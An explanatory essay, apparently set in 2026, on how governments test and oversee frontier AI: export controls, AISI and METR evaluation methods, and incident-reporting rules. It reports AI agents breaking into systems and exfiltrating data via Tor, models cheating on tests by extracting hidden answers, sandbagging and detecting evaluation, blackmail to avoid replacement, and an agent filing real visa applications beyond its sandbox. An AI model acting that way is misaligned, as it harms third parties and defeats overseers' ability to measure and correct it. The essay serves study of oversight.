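# National government strategies for understanding and controlling advanced AI

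## The problem a government faces

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Such a system can write software, answer questions in law or medicine and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A system at the frontier this year will probably fall behind it next year. Each system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that a company has tuned on data. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. A host country is one whose law applies to the headquarters and main data centres of such companies, and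 most countries are not in that position.

Every government has to decide whether to buy advanced AI systems, how to defend hospitals and power grids against people who misuse AI, and whether to let a company release a system. A few companies hold most of the relevant facts, and a decision achieves nothing unless the government can make a company, or anyone else who has a copy of the system, act on it.

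Public institutions for this work are new. Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced models, in November 2023. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the AI order that his predecessor, Joe Biden, had signed in October 2023. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) that February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. (It has been CAISSI since October 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme for government access to new models. In July AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and by late August a congressman wanted containment rules in a pending AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment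 language in FRONTIER Act*). Six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House on 29 September. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By 4 December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models.

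### From training to release

Developers need compute, meaning specialised chips and time to run them, to build and operate a model. In pre-training, which can last for months, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of data, and after each batch the training software adjusts the model's numbers, known as weights, to reduce the error. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and rewards it for completing tasks until it behaves like a usable assistant. No engineer writes the weights by hand, and nobody can yet tell from them what the model can do, so the developer has to find out through structured tests, called evaluations. A government inspector also has to rely on tests, because there is no blueprint to check as there is for a bridge or an aircraft.

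The company then deploys the model internally, and its own staff use it, for example to write code or to help build its successor. This can go on for months before release, and the company may never release the model. Most developers then give access first to selected partners and later to the public, while running the model on servers they control. Some publish the weights instead, so anyone can download and run a copy.

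A government can observe some of these stages more easily than others. Data centres are large and use a great deal of power, and chips are physical goods, so officials can count both, license chip exports and refuse building permits. They can then estimate roughly how much training a company could do, but they learn almost nothing about the resulting model. During training and internal deployment, outsiders learn only what the developer chooses to disclose, unless a law requires more. Under the June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. This pre-deployment access may begin long after the company's own staff started using the model. Developers may also ask earlier whether a model still under development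 falls within the scheme. Some legislators want information from earlier in the process. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that a revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

After a company releases a model on its own servers, anyone can test it, and the company can switch it off for everybody within hours. Once the weights are public, neither the company nor the state can recall the copies.

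### Understanding and control

A government understands advanced AI when it knows enough to decide what to do about it, and controls it when it can make that decision effective. Control has two parts: legal authority (a law permits the state to act) and practical ability (the action works). A state can have understanding without control or legal authority without practical ability, and the reverse of each is also possible. Most of the examples are from the summer of 2026.

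On 12 June, the US government restricted access to two AI models without much visible understanding of them. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cyber defenders. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that gave no specifics of the security concern. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official responsible for export controls later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. The Brennan Center pointed out in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the classified testing process under the June order could not yet have existed.

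Officials had been alarmed by a report from Amazon researchers of a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software flaws. According to Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, the government had withdrawn a widely used product over an ability that other products already had. Officials said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that they felt they had "proof", according to a secondhand account in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out a reasonable case for acting first, which is that if a jailbreak might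 give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious move is to stop access and argue the technical merits afterwards. The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the technique. It is still unclear whether officials knew more than they wrote down, but they had the power to stop the model before they had a settled way to test it.

Britain had the reverse problem. AISI was one of the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the British government knew more about the model than most governments did. But an American order cut off British users' access that evening, and as worded, it also covered AISI's British staff.

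Two weeks later, the government was able to limit a model launch without a clear legal basis. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. No statute required this, and the June order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress calls the outcome licensing in all but name, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Fable 5 letter may also lack a firm legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether offering access to a model counts as a "release" of controlled technology under the export rules.

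One example of legal authority without practical ability is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that protects civilian networks. The June order gives it a role in building the classified tests. By then, the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, the Brennan Center reported, and was proposing to cut another $700 million from its budget.

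### The argument for independent public knowledge

These cases are relevant to the wider argument that a state needs knowledge of advanced AI from sources other than the companies. That argument rests on three premises, some stronger than others.

Important public decisions depend on facts about advanced AI systems. In the Fable 5 case, the relevant fact was uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the other means they have. Withdrawing the model made sense if the jailbreak gave attackers a new capability, but it protected hardly anyone if older models could do the same work. The June order's clearinghouse for software flaws faces a similar question, because the flaws to repair first are presumably those that current models find easily. Some decisions don't depend on such facts. Hospitals, for example, should keep offline backups whatever the latest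 model can do.

Developers hold most of these facts and have a stake in how others read them. This looks like the safest of the three premises. Anthropic had the model, the usage records and the engineers who had built the safeguards. It had also filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. That does not make its account false, and other people with access to the weaker models could repeat the comparison. But even the government testers' verdict that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" comes from Anthropic's announcement, in the company's words. Amazon, which gave the warning, sells AI services too. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that nobody should accept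 AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on trust in institutions, without verifiable evidence.

The more contestable claim is that no private party can fully replace a state tester with security clearance and public duties. Representative Josh Gottheimer made it in November, arguing that outside testing organisations help but lack the capacity and clearances to stand in for government reviews, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearance matters for some tests. To judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and states classify much of that information. Public duties matter because a public body answers to a legislature and the courts, while a private evaluator usually works under a contract, with access that the developer can withdraw.

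The White House decided to keep its review framework secret. De Mooy (2026) found in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the process had no published criteria or defined timelines. She accepts pre-release review in principle and points out that export rules have for decades combined public thresholds with classified assessment methods. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. A government tester working under a secret framework has the clearance to do the job, but the public has little means of knowing whether it does so properly.

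If the premises hold, a state should employ people who can test these systems and critically assess other people's tests. The premises do not show that it should license models. A government that wanted to leave developers alone would need the same expertise to know whether it safely could. That expertise does make licensing easier to introduce later. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the June order rules out compulsory approval and, in the same section, creates the government benchmark that compulsory approval would need.

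Critics reply that outside evaluators are enough. Illinois has passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), and the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The think tank AEI would rather let standards grow out of practitioners' experience. It admits that this is slower and messier than licensing, but argues that such standards adapt and are less likely to shield incumbents from new rivals. Much of this is right. An outside auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures without access to secrets. The objection is weaker for weapons and serious cyberattacks, and in every field someone in government must be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, particularly when the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

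History gives some support to the complaint that the state will always lag. The United States created its Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The June order allows at most 30 days for tests, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and disputes between testers and developers could easily last longer than that. Still, measuring a model costs far less than building one, and government testers examined Fable 5 before its launch because the developer gave them access. Some of the lag results from budget decisions. Senate appropriators proposed in November to spend more than $60 million on critical posts at CISA, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic has offered government testers computing capacity and technical staff, which would narrow the gap but make the testers rely on the company they are testing. A state can realistically hope to keep pace on a few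 dangerous capabilities while trailing on the rest.

The worry that state expertise invites military use is harder to answer. Staff who can test whether a model breaks into networks can also help use it to do so. Days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum to speed up AI adoption across the national security agencies. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) predicts that the order will make it harder for developers to maintain "no military use" clauses. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The James Madison Institute adds that an administration that vets models before release can extract other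 concessions from developers.

The best reply is that armed forces will acquire this expertise anyway, and without civilian testers they would be the only informed part of the state. That supports having civilian testers, but it does not resolve the concern when the testers belong to an intelligence agency. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers. Gottheimer's own bill, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would also send models to the NSA for review, while the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

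## What AI systems can do and how a government finds out

Any agency that tests a model must first decide what to measure. Capability is what a system can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Uplift, the central issue in the Fable 5 dispute, is how much the system adds to what its users can already do. A model might be able to break into a company's network but almost never do so unasked, and it might add little to what a professional hacker can already do.

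Capability testers try to get the best performance they can from a model. They give it good tools, ample computing time and clear instructions, and they ask the developer to switch off its safety filters. One genuine success shows that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out.

In a propensity test, pushing would spoil the result, because a model that follows an order to attack shows nothing about what it would do without one. The testers build a realistic situation in which the model can misbehave or not, run it many times and count. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install.)

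Such rates depend heavily on how researchers design the scenario. In an Anthropic study, models resorted to blackmail after the researchers had closed off the alternatives one by one. Lynch, one of the researchers, defended the design in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, arguing that the model could still have accepted being replaced. That is a fair defence of the study as a stress test, but the rate in ordinary use is still unknown. Comparing two models in the same scenario is safer than treating either model's rate as a forecast.

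Measuring uplift requires human volunteers. One group gets the model, another gets only an internet connection, and both attempt the same task. These trials are slow, so the model is usually no longer at the frontier by the time the results appear.

### An evaluation from start to finish

AISI's tests of whether a model can take over a corporate network show how the steps fit together.

Testers start from a threat model, which sets out the steps from an AI capability to a harm and who or what acts at each step. For example, a criminal steals an employee's password and directs a model to attack the company's network. The model takes over one machine after another, and the criminal then locks the files and demands a ransom. The testers choose the step that AI would change most, which here is the spread through the network.

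Next they need tasks that stand in for that link. AISI uses short "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to find a hidden string of characters. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a long series of actions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step range named The Last Ones, which runs from first reconnaissance to complete takeover.

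A human baseline makes the score meaningful. AISI estimates that the range would take a person about 20 hours. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of its short cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Baselines in other fields need careful reading. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models beat people with PhDs by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions. But the experts scored only 38%, so a model 60% better still gets roughly four questions in ten wrong.

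Elicitation means getting a system to show its full capability, through prompts, tools and computing time. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of a long task. Two weeks of such work on one model raised its success rate on AISI's practice tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tunes its set-up on a small practice set and then scores the model on separate tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Scoring the model on the tasks used for tuning would inflate the result.

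Testing what AI systems can do under realistic conditions is itself risky. In the summer of 2026 AISI ran a cyber evaluation with internet access and without the developers' filters, to match what a capable attacker could do. On 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network. The AI agents being tested had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

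The testers then repeat each task, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Three successes in ten runs give a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 65% for the true success rate, provided that the runs are independent. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur only about one time in forty, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, which gives an interval of 26% to 88%. Two equally good versions could differ by three or more successes in about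 a quarter of such comparisons. The better evidence of progress is that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs.

For many decisions the exact rate hardly matters. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can try ten times has a 97% chance of getting in at least once. Even at 7%, the chance is about one in two. Both figures assume that failed attempts go unnoticed. AISI's ranges did not test that assumption, because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

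Interpreting a test score also means reading what the model did, because a model that refuses a task, or whose tools break, gets the same zero as one that lacks the skill. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test records that found both refusals and faults in tool use.

Finally, someone has to tell ministers what the tests found. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, before that report, AISI had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies. The public report does not name models or developers. A minister deciding about a particular product needs those names, along with the exact version, the computing budget, the interval around each score and a list of what the testers did not try.

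### What AISI has found

The Trends Report pools two years of tests on more than 30 systems. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. By late 2025, the figure was 50%, and one model had completed tasks that normally require ten years' experience. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 40% by mid-2025. At troubleshooting laboratory experiments, models scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who scored about 40%.

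AISI also tested skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. On 11 simplified tasks, the best success rate rose from below 5% in early 2023 to above 60% in summer 2025. The models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing time, but poorly at later ones, such as keeping access to a machine. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world at that point. Its testers also found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. This took ten minutes of expert time for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

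The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), warns that these are controlled tests and not real-world use. The tests may overstate what models can do in practice because real networks have defenders, or understate it because real attackers can spend more on a task than AISI did. The institute says it may generally underestimate models' capabilities.

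Some of these figures were out of date within months. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Developers keep their strongest models on their own servers, but anyone can download open-weight models. AISI found in July that the leading open-weight models trailed the strongest closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A government that finds a dangerous cyber skill in a closed model can use that lag to estimate roughly how long defenders have before the skill is available to everyone.

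### Time horizons and doubling times

Scores on a fixed test stop being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced an alternative measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the fitted chance that the model succeeds is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, the task length at which this chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model can work alone. The model's success rate can differ between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon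 of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and it solved about a third of the tasks of around that length every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

The measure also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do a civil servant's day of work.

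In 2026 the best models became hard to measure. To place the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and few were left for the best models. Its current set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. AISI has the same problem with its short cyber tasks, where Mythos Preview solved all six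 of the longest ones every time.

Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are somewhat firmer than estimates of any single model's horizon. The original METR work found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Time Horizon 1.1 put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. The following February, it estimated 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept that figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one.

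Over a two-year legislative cycle, the length of tasks that AI models can handle grows by a factor of 8 if it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of 64 if it doubles every four. If models can handle one-hour tasks when a legislature convenes, the slower trend takes them to tasks of a full working day by the end of the cycle, and the faster one to tasks of eight working days. AISI cautions that its curve is not a prediction, and longer tasks do not translate directly into more harm. But a legislature that uses today's best score to define an exceptional model in statute should expect ordinary products to pass that score before the next election.

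### Novices in the biology laboratory

Biology shows why a high capability score doesn't settle the question of uplift. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this doesn't mean the success rate was 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have.

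In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do tasks in a physical laboratory with either AI models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

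That result counts against the idea that AI had already turned beginners into competent virologists by the summer of 2025. It is weaker evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the AI group was 1.4 times as successful on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a slight handicap to a large benefit. AISI's unpublished laboratory studies were more worrying. Novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed, although more diligent participants may have consulted it more.

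A health or security minister can reasonably conclude from the trial that practical skill was still a barrier in 2025. The trial cannot show whether that is still true with the models of late 2026, and no comparable laboratory trial of those models has appeared.

### How a result can mislead

The most common error is to end a test too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared scores at different budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the estimated cyber horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the tasks that matter most for serious attacks. It also understates the trend, which was about 60% steeper over the past year at the higher budget.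 A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Spending more on computing does not always improve a model's performance. On a health benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. According to METR (2026), a single score is enough if further spending barely changes it, but otherwise the evaluator has to report how performance rises with cost.

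The harness can matter as much as the budget. AISI found that in late 2024, the best outside harnesses achieved an average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering tasks, almost 40% higher than the strongest model with a minimal harness. On the institute's own cyber practice tasks, an improved harness reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original used. Giving every model the same simple harness allows a fair comparison, but the result with the best available harness is more relevant to an official who wants to know what a skilled user could do with a model.

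Other errors inflate the score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it analysed sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI later asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff therefore read the transcripts before publishing a score, and to the institute's knowledge no undetected cheating has affected its published results.

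METR (2026) could not rescue its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in that way. The model had, among other things, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
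| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Models can also recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to reveal nothing about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out some of the institute's recent research. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual, which would spoil a propensity test. It might also deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. Models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. For the Trends Report, AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs that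 models sandbagged without being told to and found none, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently.

Finding no sandbagging in 2,700 transcripts does not rule it out. If a model misbehaved in 3% of runs, the chance of 100 clean runs in a row would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%. A hundred clean runs are therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. In general, the highest rate still plausible after a series of clean runs is about three divided by the number of runs. For 2,700 transcripts that is about 0.1%, but only for sandbagging that the monitor could have detected. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and at that rate a service that handles a million requests a day would still have a thousand incidents daily.

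METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that training had taught it to hide them. A standard test before release cannot distinguish a model that has fewer faults from one that hides its faults, because the evidence is in the developer's internal systems.

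The same is true of models that developers use internally, which a government never sees if it tests only finished products. METR still evaluates individual models, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also proposes that developers share evidence about incidents inside the company, whether their own AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the development of new models.

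### "No dangerous capability found"

A minister who reads this phrase in a briefing learns that one version of a model, with certain tools and a certain budget, failed certain tasks. The finding deserves considerable weight if the model failed even the easy early steps of the threat scenario, if additional computing had stopped improving its score, and if the transcripts show that it made real attempts rather than refusing or being hampered by broken tools. It deserves little weight if the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

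AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the equipment that runs industrial plant. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI warned at the time against concluding that the model posed no threat to power stations, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Even ten failures in ten attempts would have been compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. The next month, AISI reported that an updated version of the same model had completed the range in three of ten attempts.

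The phrase can justify a limited decision, such as not delaying a release on cyber grounds this month, but not telling parliament that the model is safe, because a capability test doesn't measure how the model behaves when nobody has told it to attack. Repairs to hospital or power-grid security shouldn't be put off either, because a rival's model may already have the missing skill. The minister should also ask when the testers will repeat the work and whether the developer has to tell them if it changes the model before then.

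## How governments obtain information from developers

Developers have current information about how their newest models perform, which governments need but usually lack and cannot easily check. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Testing a model before release provides only part of what officials need. They also need to know which models a company already uses internally, what it plans to train next and how much compute it has for that training. They need to hear promptly about security breaches, because stolen weights cannot be retrieved, and about incidents in which a model acted against its operators' wishes. They also need to know how far a company has automated its AI research, because a company whose models do much of the work of building their successors may produce the next one sooner, with fewer people who understand how it was built.

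Little of this information normally becomes public. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) pointed out in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed less about their finances and operations than listed companies, because American law lets private firms raise vast sums without public filings. A company that lists on the stock market publishes a prospectus, but this describes risks to investors, who rarely need technical details such as which steps of a cyberattack a model can perform.

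### Degrees of access

Testers can have several kinds of access to a model. With access through an interface, they send requests to the developer's servers and read the replies, much as a customer does. They can show that the model has a dangerous skill this way, but the developer's filters may block some tests, and the developer can see every request. If the developer switches the filters off and explains how they work, testers can measure the model and its safeguards separately.

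Access to the weights lets an agency run the model on its own machines. The agency can then keep its questions secret, which matters when they draw on classified knowledge of weapons. It can also retrain the model briefly on solved examples of a task. A sudden jump in the score suggests the model had more ability than it had shown. The agency must also protect its copy of the weights from theft by foreign spies.

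*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a government agency the authority to investigate the cause of an incident, with extensive black-box access (to a model's inputs and outputs) and some white-box access (to its inner workings). Black-box access is often enough to reproduce a fault, but finding the cause usually takes more. Neither kind of access shows what happened inside the company. To learn whether managers overrode a warning, or how many AI agents run unattended overnight, officials need to question staff and check their answers against records.

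### The June order and its unpublished framework

The main voluntary channel in the United States is the June order's scheme, under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model. The scheme creates no licensing requirement. Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, provides for a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers may help officials choose the trusted partners who receive a model next. Government access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The section contains no penalty for declining to take part and does not mention internal use or incidents.

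Officials had finished the framework by early August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

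Only participating companies see the details of the White House's framework for testing AI models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so American allies have to guess at them. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

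The Commerce Department has separate testing agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Like the June order, these agreements can reveal a good deal, but only about the models a company hands over. Testers also have to confirm that customers get the version they tested. They can rerun a sample of tests after release, or record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint helps only if someone can later check it against the weights on the company's servers.

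### What companies must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, share most of their design. Their main duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, with faster reporting when lives are in imminent danger. New York is also creating a developer-funded office to receive the reports. Illinois' SB 315 adds an annual independent audit.

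Both states define an incident narrowly. In New York, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the same applies to loss of control. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls counts if it does so outside a test and in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Under a literal reading, if a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until someone was killed or injured, which would be too late for the government to prevent that harm.

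Federal agencies have written a wider definition for voluntary use. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. They also define a near-miss. They do not count an action as uninstructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it, because that is an ordinary cyberattack on the agent.

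The two definitions lead to different results in a recent case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The state laws probably didn't require a report because nobody was hurt, but the case fits the federal definition of a control incident well.

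Anthropic reported the episode itself, and the White House responded by announcing a duty for all AI companies. In a statement, the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump had created on 4 October, called notification and repair a national security obligation, but specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Days later, the force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a reporting process and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

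Such an obligation probably does not exist in law yet. MeriTalk (2026) reported that on 17 October Jay Clayton, who heads the force, was still giving reasons to consider compulsory reporting. His recommendations are due after 120 days, in February 2027. According to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, Michael promised in early November to publish, within a week or two, all the laws that already apply to AI developers. Most companies may comply anyway, because ignoring the October statement would annoy an administration that had already cut off one developer's products. That risk would have little effect on a company that expected reporting to do more damage than silence.

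Incident reports also depend on the developer noticing the incident. The first of the visa applications dates from May, and Anthropic told the State Department in October. Officials can compare company reports with the affected organisations' records, but those records also have gaps. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some organisations never noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into their systems over the summer.

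President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest AI models to tell the US government about their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. This requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order.

### Information requests in the European Union

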